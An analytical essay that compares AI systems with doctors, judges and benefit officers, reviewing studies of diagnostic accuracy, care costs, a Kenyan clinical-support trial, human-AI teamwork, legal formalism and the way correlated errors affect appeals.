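In the version that the journal Science published in 2026, the doctors could consult reference works. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult published cases, compared with 36.1% for the doctors. On 325 cases from emergency department records, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. The system's lead was still large, but closer to twofold than fourfold. Its tests would also have cost between a third and a half as much as the doctors' tests.

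The system got its answers from a second AI agent using existing records, though, not from a patient, according to *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026). A confused or frightened patient may leave out the important symptom, and a doctor has to notice that something is missing.

A 2026 study by Rao and colleagues in JAMA Network Open was less favourable to AI. According to M3 Global Research's summary, models tended to settle on a diagnosis while several were still possible. A test that scores only the final diagnosis can miss this fault, because a model that commits too early will often be right anyway.

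### Emergency patients in Boston

Brodeur and colleagues also tested AI on the records of 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of a large Boston hospital. They used each record as it stood at three moments: triage, when staff decide how urgent the case is; the first assessment by an emergency doctor; and admission to a ward or intensive care. At each point, two attending physicians and the full version of OpenAI's o1 each listed up to five possible diagnoses. The experiment did not affect the patients' care.

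Two other attending physicians scored the lists from 0 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. The blinding worked, since one answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%. The table shows how often each type of list contained the exact diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First assessment by a doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
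| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right about 51 patients, and the two doctors were right about 42 and 38. By admission, o1 was only two patients ahead of the better doctor, and the researchers found significant differences only at the two earlier stages. o1's lead was largest when there was least information, which is also when a quick correct guess is most useful.

This is better evidence than a score on teaching cases, because nobody had tidied the records for a test. But two doctors are a small sample, and at admission they were nine percentage points apart, almost as far apart as o1 and the better doctor were at triage. The scoring was also noisy, since the two markers gave the same score only 54% of the time. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, adds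 that the paper doesn't show which patients the model got wrong, so its mistakes might be concentrated among elderly people or those who don't speak English.

The doctors in the experiment, like the model, had only the text. That made it a fair test of reading records, but it left out much of the information doctors normally use. In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026), Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior researchers, says he examines patients, hears the hesitation in their voices and phones other people to find out more. He thinks models are good at combining information that a doctor has collected but not at those other parts of diagnosis. He also told Michigan Public that o1 would probably have done less well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

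Emergency doctors also make decisions that depend only partly on the diagnosis, such as whom to treat first and whom to send home. A doctor who suspects the wrong infection may still prescribe an antibiotic that cures the actual one. So o1's nine extra correct diagnoses at triage don't mean that it would have saved nine patients from harm.

The study's age affects the comparison in the other direction. Thomas Buckley, who co-led it, called o1 "ancient history" in machine learning terms, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World E.R. Patients in a New Study*. Most medical results published in journals in 2026 come from models released in 2024 or 2025, so they probably understate how well the models of late 2026 would read the same records.

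### The cost of being thorough

A model can be better than a doctor at diagnosing diseases but worse at deciding what to do about them. In a 2026 NEJM AI study, researchers gave 20 general-purpose language models 200 real notes from clinics and emergency departments and asked for a care plan for each. TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* reports that the models' plans would have cost an average of $314 per visit, compared with $97 for the treating doctors' plans. The doctors had ordered no diagnostic tests in about two thirds of the cases, but the models added tests in 45% to 79% of those.

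Ordering more tests is like lowering the threshold for detention, since it catches more disease but also produces more false alarms. Nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed clinical guidelines and included something the doctor had left out, so some of the extra tests were worthwhile. The models may have added the rest because they gave a lot of weight to missing a disease and almost none to ordering an unnecessary test. Telling them to save money reduced the excess but didn't remove it.

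MAI-DxO, by contrast, chose cheaper tests than doctors did, after its designers made it consider prices. This suggests that a model's overspending depends partly on how much importance people tell it to give to cost. The doctors' plans aren't a perfect standard, since a plan can be cheap because the doctor missed something. Still, the study is decent evidence that a high diagnostic score doesn't guarantee sensible decisions.

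### Better decisions in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and are not physicians. The company built AI Consult, a tool that reads what the officer types during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with advice if something looks wrong. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study co-written by several Penda employees, examined 39,849 visits to see whether the tool reduced mistakes. The results were encouraging enough to justify a randomised trial.

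Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report that trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Officers with the tool could ignore its advice.

A panel of experienced Kenyan family physicians then reviewed 2,000 of the visits. With AI, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the notes and the treatment plan. But the panel rated what the officers had recorded, and the officers could copy in the tool's suggestions, so some of the improvement may be in the records rather than the care.

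The panel also looked at 1,000 red alerts, which warn of a serious problem. It judged the AI's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought their response was justified in only 284 cases. At least 484 of the unjustified responses came from officers who had followed at least some of the advice, and many of these officers probably left out the part that mattered. Because the tool had flagged all these cases as serious, they don't show how often clinical officers make mistakes in general, but they are good evidence that people often fail to make full use of correct advice.

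### Why the patients did about as well either way

The trial mainly measured how many patients had a "treatment failure" within 14 days, which meant coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency or hospital care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. This happened to 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%. The margin of error ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the tool may have had a useful benefit or none.

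The trial was too small to distinguish these possibilities. Its planners chose a size that would probably detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, which is a lot to expect from a tool that gives advice. If AI really prevented a quarter of the failures, cutting the rate to 1.5%, a trial of this size would have about 93 failures without AI and 70 with it. It would have only about a one-in-three chance of finding a significant difference, after allowing for the similarity between patients of the same officer, as the planners did. For rarer outcomes, such as death or a hospital stay, researchers might need more than 100,000 patients, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

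Better decisions may also have had little room to improve outcomes. About 98% of patients treated without AI had no treatment failure, partly because many common illnesses go away on their own. Recovery also depends on whether patients can afford the medicine and remember to take it. Penda already audited its officers' work and gave them feedback, so the tool might help more in a worse clinic. Officers in the two groups worked side by side and could have shared what they learned. Fourteen days is also too short to see the benefit of treating high blood pressure.

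A less encouraging explanation is that the advice changed what officers wrote in their notes more than how they treated patients. The researchers found no clear difference in how often feverish patients got the right antibiotic treatment, or in how often officers diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition. Some of these groups were small, so this isn't conclusive, but officers also followed many red alerts only partly, which fits this explanation.

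The physician Sumant Ranji argues that the trial shows why better scores on medical tasks are not enough. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he writes that hospitals have spent decades measuring whether staff follow recommended steps, and have learned that doing better on these measures doesn't always mean better care. He is right that we shouldn't infer healthier patients from better notes. But the trial never tested the AI alone, so it can't show whether the AI or the officers made better decisions. And if raising the odds of a good rating by 70% hardly affects patients' health within two weeks, a doctor's better judgment might be just as hard to detect by the same measure.

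Other evidence about real patients is also limited. In 2025 researchers let Google's medical chatbot, AMIE, interview 98 patients before their appointments at a Boston clinic, while clinicians watched. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that no conversation had to be stopped for safety. This suggests that dangerous situations are not common, but a system that caused them in 3% of conversations would still have about a 5% chance of completing 98 conversations without any.

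A small part of medicine has stronger results. In a 2023 randomised trial that Medical Economics describes, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose doctors adjusted it. The AI may have worked faster largely because it could check on patients between appointments, which benefits patients but isn't evidence that the doctors judged each dose less well. Randomised trials have also supported using AI to read medical images, which Topol (2026), in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, considers AI's most significant contribution to medicine so far.

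### Doctors who use AI

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI at the task, but produced worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better. It covered 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. A doctor with AI may therefore do worse than the AI alone, even though the doctor can accept good advice and reject bad advice.

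To see how this can happen, suppose a doctor reviews 1,000 of an AI's answers. She corrects half of its mistakes but also replaces a tenth of its right answers with wrong ones.

| AI's right answers alone | Mistakes she corrects | Right answers she spoils | Right answers after her review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 150 | 70 | **780** |
| **900** | 50 | 90 | 860 |
| **990** | 5 | 99 | 896 |

Her skill is the same in every row, but with a better AI she has fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil. If she corrects a share c of the mistakes and spoils a share s of the right answers, her review helps only when the AI's accuracy is below c / (c + s), which here is 83%. If she spoiled only one right answer in 100, that limit would rise to 98%. The finding therefore depends on how well doctors can tell when to intervene, just as the value of a judge's overrides of a risk tool depends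 on how well the judge can tell.

The doctors in the table of written cases failed in two different ways. On the diagnostic cases, GPT-4 alone scored 92% and doctors using it scored 76%, hardly better than doctors without it, so they seem to have made little use of its advice. On the cases about managing care, doctors with GPT-4 scored 41% and GPT-4 alone scored 42%. Xing suggests that these doctors may have deferred to the AI without thinking for themselves. If so, they gained something from its advice but would also have copied its mistakes.

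Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to get doctors and AI to work together better. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case separately from the doctor. It then had to list where the two analyses agreed and disagreed, and criticise both. Of the 70 US doctors, 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own and 43 gave theirs first. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing it and 82% afterwards. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of the doctors who used it.

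This is encouraging, because an earlier trial with the same cases had found no significant benefit from ordinary GPT-4. The new design nearly closed the gap between the doctors and the AI, though the team did no better than the AI alone. Some of the rise from 75% to 82% may have come from taking a second look at the case, which the trial didn't test separately. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the second look improved the doctors' answers in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%.

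The order mattered for the AI as well. Its analysis contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An AI that has read the doctor's answer therefore isn't giving a fully independent opinion, and a hospital that wants one should hide the answer from the AI.

Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes a later clinical trial in which certified diagnostic software saved doctors time but didn't make their diagnoses more accurate. Everett's trial used written cases, so it isn't clear whether its gains would hold in a busy clinic.

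### The case for leaving the doctor out

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues make the strongest version of the argument against human supervision. They claim that AI already rivals or beats doctors at five tasks: getting information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to grow, because models are improving while doctors who rely on them may lose their skills. Applying the finding about human-AI teams, they argue that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, a doctor who corrects it will do more harm than good. They conclude that AI alone will probably provide the best care in these tasks, and that it could be ready for some of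 them by 2030.

Much of the evidence in epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) comes from simulations. In 159 simulated consultations, for example, the AI system AMIE chose appropriate treatment in 90% of cases and primary care doctors in 37%. The article makes exceptions for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors and the two work best together, and for surgery and other physical procedures, which still need people.

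Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, which provides care with AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. epocrates also notes that the authors dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used old versions of ChatGPT. Much of the authors' evidence also comes from outdated models, but relying on it is more defensible, because if an old model beat doctors, a newer one probably would too, while an old model's failure is only weak evidence that newer ones would fail.

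It is more doubtful that an AI that is better at the task would also do better without a doctor. In *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), Emanuel says that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it are more likely to add errors than to find them. That is true if doctors override it about as freely as they do now. One argument that they will is that people tend to distrust algorithms, and experts most of all. But *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty adopted advice at almost the same rate whether they thought it came from AI or from a human specialist. This suggests that distrust of machines isn't fixed, though it doesn't show that doctors can tell good advice from bad.

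Counting errors also treats them all as equally serious. If a doctor changes ten of an AI's correct answers to wrong but harmless ones, and catches one fatal mistake, the team is less accurate than the AI alone, but the doctor may have saved a life. Most studies of human-AI teams can't show how often this happens.

Medical organisations reject the conclusion. The American College of Physicians holds that AI should support doctors' decisions and not replace them, and the American Medical Association (AMA) prefers to call AI "augmented intelligence" for the same reason. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, asks whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Patients' current preferences are weak evidence about which care is safer, though perhaps few would want this.

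The AMA makes a better argument in the framework it published that month, which Southwick quotes. It says that doctors remain responsible for balancing competing risks and for fitting decisions to each patient's circumstances and goals. Most of the tests that AI has won leave this out. Whether a frail man of 85 should have a risky operation depends on what he hopes to do with the time he has left, which a diagnosis score doesn't measure. The finding that some models ordered three times as much care as doctors also supports the AMA's caution. But a doctor with only ten minutes may never ask such a patient what he wants, and the framework, like the older ideal of judgment, describes what doctors should do without showing how well they do it.

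The cardiologist Eric Topol objects that the claim remains unproven because the studies don't come from real-world medicine. Emanuel largely agrees about the evidence, and says unsettled rules on liability, payment and regulation make it hard to collect more.

A convincing trial would randomly assign similar patients to a doctor, a doctor with AI, or AI alone with a doctor on call, and follow their health long enough to detect a difference. It could start with routine tasks such as adjusting blood pressure medicine, where the outcome is easy to measure and a mistake is usually easy to reverse. It could also test a narrower job for the doctor, who would look for facts the AI didn't have, such as a patient's obvious distress, and otherwise leave the AI's answers unchanged.

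## Legal cases without an agreed right answer

A later test can show whether a doctor's diagnosis was right, but no such test exists for most legal rulings. In 2024 the US appeals judge Kevin Newsom considered whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Dictionaries didn't settle the question, so he asked ChatGPT. He told a panel at Harvard Law School that he thought its answer might show how people ordinarily use the word, but that he didn't think judges should let a chatbot decide the case.

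No later event will show whether a court ruled correctly about the trampoline. This is a deeper problem than the missing outcomes in bail records, which researchers can at least estimate within a range. People could know everything about the trampoline and the policy and still disagree about the ruling. An appeal only adds the opinions of more senior judges. Researchers who compare judges with AI on such questions have to choose what to score them against, and that choice can determine which does better.

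### Rules, standards and two views of judging

Suppose the law lets a tenant appeal against an eviction "within 30 days". Lawyers call this a rule, because lawmakers settled its content in advance and applying it only requires counting the days. If the law said "within a reasonable time", it would be a standard, and a judge would have to work out much of its content after the tenant had acted. With a rule, people know in advance what the law requires, but the result will sometimes be bad, for example when a tenant files on day 31 because she was in hospital. A standard allows the judge to accept her appeal, but she can't be sure that he will, and another judge might refuse.

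A formalist judge applies the law to the facts and ignores everything else, so he would enforce the 30-day limit. Legal realists, who became influential in the United States in the early twentieth century, argued that judges' decisions also depend on fairness, policy and sympathy, whatever their written opinions say. Some realists add that this is a good thing. That claim needs separate evidence, because a record of judges departing from rules doesn't show that they should have.

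### Sympathy in a war-crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, tested the realists' description. They gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at an international war-crimes tribunal. The briefs focused on one simple legal issue. Some judges saw a precedent that supported the lower court's decision, and others saw one that went against it. The researchers also varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, which had no legal bearing on the appeal.

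The precedent had no detectable effect on whether judges upheld the lower court's decision, but the rate at which they upheld it differed by 45% between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant.

Only 32 judges took part (some later work counts 31), so about 16 saw each defendant. Such a big gap is unlikely to be due to luck, but its true size is very uncertain. The experiment also can't show that judges ignore precedent, because a study of this size would usually fail to detect it if the precedent had shifted their decisions by 25 percentage points. Spamann and Klöhn describe the precedent as weak, so a judge who gave it little weight may have been reading the law correctly.

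In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same case to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Its decisions depended strongly on the precedent and not on sympathy for the defendant. Law students had responded the same way in an earlier version of the experiment. The researchers then tried to make the model decide more like the judges, for instance by telling it to consider sympathy or to predict how a panel of judges would rule. Posner and Saran report in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* that even when the model acknowledged the sympathetic facts, it dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

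They take GPT-4o's similarity to students as a sign that it is the worse judge. They reason that a model that decides like a student must be worse than the professionals, unless students are better judges than professionals. Norton and Rapoport, a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, quote this reasoning in *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (2025).

This assumes that judges differ from students because they have learned something useful. They may have, but judges rarely find out whether sympathy led to a better decision, so they get little of the feedback people need to learn from experience. Students may follow precedent only because law schools reward it, but that doesn't make following it a mistake.

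### One car accident in eight versions

The second comparison uses an experiment from *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022), in which 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide a claim about a car accident. The accident happened in one state, Kansas or Nebraska, and both parties lived in the other. The judges had to choose which state's law applied.

Half of the versions placed the case in a Wyoming court, which follows the rule of applying the law of the state where the accident happened. The other half placed it in South Dakota, which follows the standard of applying the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The researchers took that to be the state where both people lived. They also varied which side seemed more sympathetic, which made eight versions in all.

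A study with almost twice as many judges as the war-crimes experiment found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges' decisions. It found no evidence that sympathy did, so it did not replicate the experiment's main result.

In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5. According to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech report on the paper, the model chose the legally correct law 100% of the time, while the judges did so 52% of the time.

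A score of 52% is about what flipping a coin would produce, but the judges weren't necessarily choosing at random. Klerman and Spamann (2021), an earlier version of the paper, reports that many judges gave full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages. The next table shows how two imaginary judges would score if each had a fixed preference and ignored the law.

| Court and place of accident | Legally correct result | Judge who always uses the law of the place of accident | Judge who always gives full compensation |
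|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming, accident in the state with a cap | Cap | Right | Wrong |
| Wyoming, accident in the state without a cap | Full compensation | Right | Right |
| South Dakota, accident in the state with a cap | Full compensation | Wrong | Right |
| South Dakota, accident in the state without a cap | Cap | Wrong | Wrong |
| **Score** | | **50%** | **50%** |

Both are perfectly consistent, yet they score the same as a judge who tosses a coin. The overall score therefore doesn't separate noise from a steady preference, whether the preference is a bias or a considered view about fairness.

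The real judges showed signs of both preferences. *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Lutzi, 2023), Klerman and Spamann's summary for a law blog, reports some bias towards plaintiffs in both courts. It also reports that judges in the South Dakota version tended to use the law of the place of the accident, which was the usual American rule before the 1960s.

A flaw in the design makes this harder to interpret. The French article *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* explains that Wyoming's law differs from South Dakota's in content as well as form. Judges followed the law somewhat more often in Wyoming, though the difference was not statistically significant. If the difference was real, it could mean that rules constrain judges better than standards do, or only that judges like the law of the place of the accident.

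GPT-5's perfect score is also limited evidence, because it comes from many runs on eight versions of one accident, not from many different cases. Klerman and Spamann had published their experiment years earlier, so the model's training data may have included it. Still, the model applied both states' law correctly whichever result followed, and the judges had plenty of time for a routine question.

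The judges also worked without their usual help. Norton says she does her own research, discusses the issues with her law clerks and has often changed her mind after hearing the evidence and arguments. The judges' results after an hour alone with a packet of documents probably understate how well they apply the law in court. The task also left out much of a trial judge's work, such as deciding which witness to believe, so the model was not tested on it.

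Other models had very different scores on the same accident. Gemini 3 Pro got 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92%, o4-mini 79% and Llama 4 Maverick 75%, while Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 each got 50%. The judges' 52% was close to GPT-4.1's score, which nobody would take as a sign of judicial wisdom. The judges' score therefore isn't a sign of wisdom either without further evidence about why they departed from the law.

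### Law or justice, but not a balance

The car accident was a poor test of fairness because neither state's law was plainly unjust. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) used short cases in which following the rule conflicts with doing justice. Its six experiments, covering about 50,000 decisions, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

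People balanced the law against justice. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and ignored legal rules when told to decide by justice.

Balancing can change the outcome when tenants miss the 30-day limit. Suppose one tenant files on day 31 because she was in hospital, a second files on day 31 because he forgot, and a third files on day 90 after a long hospital stay. A judge who considers only the rule refuses all three. A judge who considers only fairness to the tenant might accept the two who were in hospital. A judge who balances might accept the first but refuse the third, because by day 90 the landlord has let the flat to another family.

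A court that used these models would therefore decide much of the outcome when it wrote the instructions, before it knew about any of the tenants. That might suit a traffic court, where people mostly want predictable fines, but it is a serious weakness where lawmakers deliberately left room for exceptions.

The models became somewhat less formalist when asked to consider sympathy for the parties or to predict what judges would decide, but they were still far more rigid than people. The same approach had failed with GPT-4o in the war-crimes case. Precedents had little effect on the models, which also seems to conflict with the results from that case. One possible explanation is that Katz and Zamir's cases already contained a clear rule, so a model that followed it didn't need a precedent.

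*How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (University of Chicago Law School) describes a 2026 lecture in which Posner suggested that models behave this way because they learn from the "official story" of law, where judges simply apply it. The unofficial influences on judges seldom get into print. This is plausible, but GPT-4.1 was presumably trained on much the same official story and still followed the law only half the time. Some of what looks like formalism in newer models may just be greater skill at working out what the law requires.

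The models' decisions in the same case also varied much less than people's did. Katz and Zamir consider this mostly a virtue, with some drawbacks. A tenant's outcome would no longer depend on which judge she got, but if the model was wrong about hospital patients, she would have no chance of getting a judge who understood the issue.

### How steady the models are

A model that ignores how sympathetic a defendant is may still be influenced by other irrelevant facts. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that models were less influenced than people by someone's prestige (the halo effect), but showed a larger "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to think better of someone's character because another person wronged them. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* reports that in sexual assault cases, models acting as jurors varied less than people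 and needed more convincing to find a defendant guilty, but had the same psychological biases.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared 26 models with people on 25 questions about reasonableness, the most common standard in law. The models' answers generally tracked people's but were more uniform, and the models occasionally treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. The models' answers also tended to favour governments and corporations more than people's answers did. This tendency could disadvantage a tenant whose landlord is a company, and a test of consistency alone would not reveal it.

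Even trivial changes in wording can affect a model's answer. Carissa Chen put 100 questions about the meaning of legal texts to 16 commercial models, in more than 800,000 queries. Telling a model that red is the best colour affected its answer about whether a tomato is a vegetable. Answers also changed over a few months. Chen concluded that models were too arbitrary to stand in for an ordinary reader, though she thought that agreement among many models, across many wordings, might show which cases are easy.

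Lawyers choose their wording to win, so courts would need to know how easily a good argument can sway a model. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tests 20 model set-ups as judges by having AI advocates of differing ability argue before them. If the better advocate tends to win whichever side it takes, a party's chances depend too much on whether it can afford the better advocate.

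Results for one version of a model may not hold for the next. GPT-4.1 scored 50% on the car accident case, and GPT-5, released about four months later, scored 100%. beSpacific's *Shifting Sands, A Cautionary Tale* points out that OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 showed how courts can build tools on models they don't control. GPT-4o was the model in the war-crimes experiment and one of the three that Katz and Zamir tested. Most of the findings about bias and rigidity come from models that are now well behind the best, so they justify testing a current model but are weak evidence of how it would perform.

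### Mistakes or discretion

Posner and Saran argue that judges' ability to depart from a rule that would lead to a bad result is a strength, though it looks like a weakness. But the same decisions could show judges misapplying the law and letting facts that should not count influence them.

Mistakes are the better explanation for the war-crimes appeal. The legal question was the same for both defendants. Aristotle defended exceptions that the lawmakers would have made, and it is hard to believe that the founders of a war-crimes tribunal wanted appeals to depend on how likeable the defendant was. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but never the defendant's traits, so a losing party could not have challenged what apparently made the difference.

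The car accident case leaves judges more discretion, at least in South Dakota. To decide which state has the most significant relationship to a dispute, a judge must weigh several connections, and could sensibly give weight to where the accident happened. Klerman and Spamann's "correct" answer is one reading of that standard, and Posner and Saran accept that a judge who departs from it may be legitimately using the discretion a standard allows. A judge might also think it unfair to cut an injured person's compensation because of which side of a state line they were on.

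But that defence is weak for the judges in Wyoming, where the rule named the state whose law applied. A cap on damages is also a decision by lawmakers about how much compensation is enough, and a judge who dislikes the cap has no general power to ignore it. The South Dakota result does not look much like flexible judgment either, since falling back on the old rule after a state has replaced it could easily be habit. Posner also said in his lecture that some judges made plain factual or legal errors.

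So these two experiments are better evidence of mistakes than of wisdom. They don't show that formalism is the right way to judge, because neither included a case in which following the law would clearly have been unjust. Katz and Zamir's experiments included such cases, and in them the models' tendency to consider one aim at a time looks like the worse failing.

### Evidence that could separate them

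A better experiment would vary the reasons for an exception separately from facts that should make no difference. Suppose two courts hear appeals from tenants who all filed a day late. Some were in hospital and others forgot. Half of each group are polite to the judge and half are rude. The table shows invented figures for how often each court accepts the late appeal.

| Tenant | Court A | Court B |
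|---|---|---|
| In hospital, polite | 80% | 65% |
| In hospital, rude | 78% | 30% |
| Forgot, polite | 12% | 60% |
| Forgot, rude | 10% | 25% |
| **Average** | **45%** | **45%** |

A researcher who counted only departures from the 30-day rule would give both courts the same score, even though Court A makes exceptions for people who could not have filed on time and Court B makes them for people with good manners. If a model were tested the same way and rejected every late filing, it would be more lawful than Court A but less fair. Anyone comparing them would have to say how much weight to give lawfulness and fairness.

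Consistent departures can still be wrong. *Bias in Choice of Law* (Klerman, 2023) used a large database of vehicle accidents and found some evidence that state courts favour residents of their own state, which would be a bias even if a court did it consistently. Because the evidence includes real cases, it also suggests that judges' preferences in choosing a state's law aren't only a product of short experiments.

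Open explanation is a useful sign of discretion. Norton says that when the law compels a result she dislikes, she will hold her nose "and do it". She may explain her objection in a footnote and urge the higher court to reconsider. This lets other people see the problem without one party losing because the judge disagrees with the law. A judge who does depart from a rule can explain why in the same way. Silence counts against the judge, though a realist would reply that judges keep quiet about fairness because the official account of judging doesn't allow them to mention it. Researchers could therefore also ask judges for their reasons in confidence.

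Being upheld on appeal is weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems. When the law sets a standard rather than a clear rule, a higher court may uphold a decision because it was one of several acceptable ones. The higher court's judges may also sympathise with the same people as the original judge. A reversal for ignoring a clear rule is more informative, but it can happen only if the losing side could afford to appeal.

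Reviewers who don't know whether a person or a machine made each decision could provide a more direct test. They should agree which facts ought to count before they see any results. Rambachan's test of bail judges needs a similar step. Some reviewers should then see the cases without the facts that ought not to count. If reviewers support a departure only when they know the defendant is likeable, they are probably making the same mistake as the judge.

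Experts can agree well enough to judge answers in at least one field where many questions have no single correct answer. Salinas (2026) compared language models with professors as tutors in such a field. The experts' preferences for the models' answers were consistent across reviewers, and they flagged 3.5% of the models' answers as harmful, compared with 12.1% of the professors'. Advising a student is much less serious than evicting a tenant, though. Fluent writing can also make a doubtful ruling look better, so reviewers should judge the result separately from the opinion that defends it.

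Law exams are another test that relies on expert graders. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) reports that professors graded OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same curve as their students. Its grades ranged from B+ to A+, not clearly better than the older o3's grades a year before. But A+ is the highest grade, so an exam can't show much progress in a model that already writes like the best students.

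Some researchers score both judges and models against the average judge, so that they don't have to choose a right answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) did this for criminal sentences. Every model was closer to the judges' average than the judges were, and the paper concludes that models this close to the average are also closer than the judges to any plausible right answer.

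A model that comes closer than most judges to their average sentence isn't necessarily more accurate than they are. The five judges in the earlier example gave sentences that averaged 6 years. A model that gives 7 years is closer to that average than most of them, and if the right sentence is 5 years, its squared error is lower than their average. But if the right sentence is 3 years, as one of the judges thought, the model's squared error is 16 and the judges' average is 13.4. Scoring against the average sentence rewards a model for having less noise, but assumes that the judges have no bias in common.

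Any panel of reviewers will bring its own values too. *Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) argues that applying a legal term always involves a value judgment, and that gathering the public's view of its meaning, through a model or otherwise, has no democratic authority. This is a good objection to letting a panel or a chatbot make law, but it is less of a problem for researchers who use a panel to find out whether judges' exceptions are defensible, as long as they report how far its members disagree.

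If well-informed reviewers split evenly on a case, more reviewing is unlikely to show that the judge or the model got it right. Posner said that in such a close case he would want a human to flip the coin, so that people could argue about it. That is a reason to care whether a judge or a model decides, even when neither can be shown to decide better.

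## Comparing failures by severity, scale and chance of correction

The method that makes fewer mistakes may still do more harm. Suppose officers in a benefits office wrongly refuse 5% of valid claims, while an automated system would wrongly refuse 3%. To know which does more harm, we also need to know what kind of mistakes each makes.

Severity means how much harm an error does. A refusal that delays a payment by a week is much less severe than one that leads to an eviction. It also matters who bears the errors. If the system mostly fails people with irregular work, the same small group may lose out every year while everyone else gets a better service. Errors are correlated when someone who gets a wrong answer from one decision-maker is likely to get one from the next. The longer an error takes to discover, the more people it can affect. Some errors are also easier to undo than others. An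 agency can refund a penalty with interest, but it can't give back a house that the bank has sold to another family.

### What an appeal can fix

Suppose officers wrongly refuse 5,000 of 100,000 people with valid claims. If officers make mistakes independently, a second officer who looks at a refused claim afresh has the same 5% chance of getting it wrong. So if everyone refused appeals once, 250 people end up without their money.

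The system wrongly refuses only 3,000 people, but it always makes mistakes on the same kinds of claim, such as those from people with two part-time jobs. An appeal to the same system produces the same answer, so all 3,000 end up without their money, twelve times as many as when officers decide. If officers hear the appeals instead, the number falls to 150.

The best arrangement here uses both the officers and the system, and an agency would miss it by comparing only one with the other. The agency therefore has to compare whole institutions, including who hears appeals and how many people appeal.

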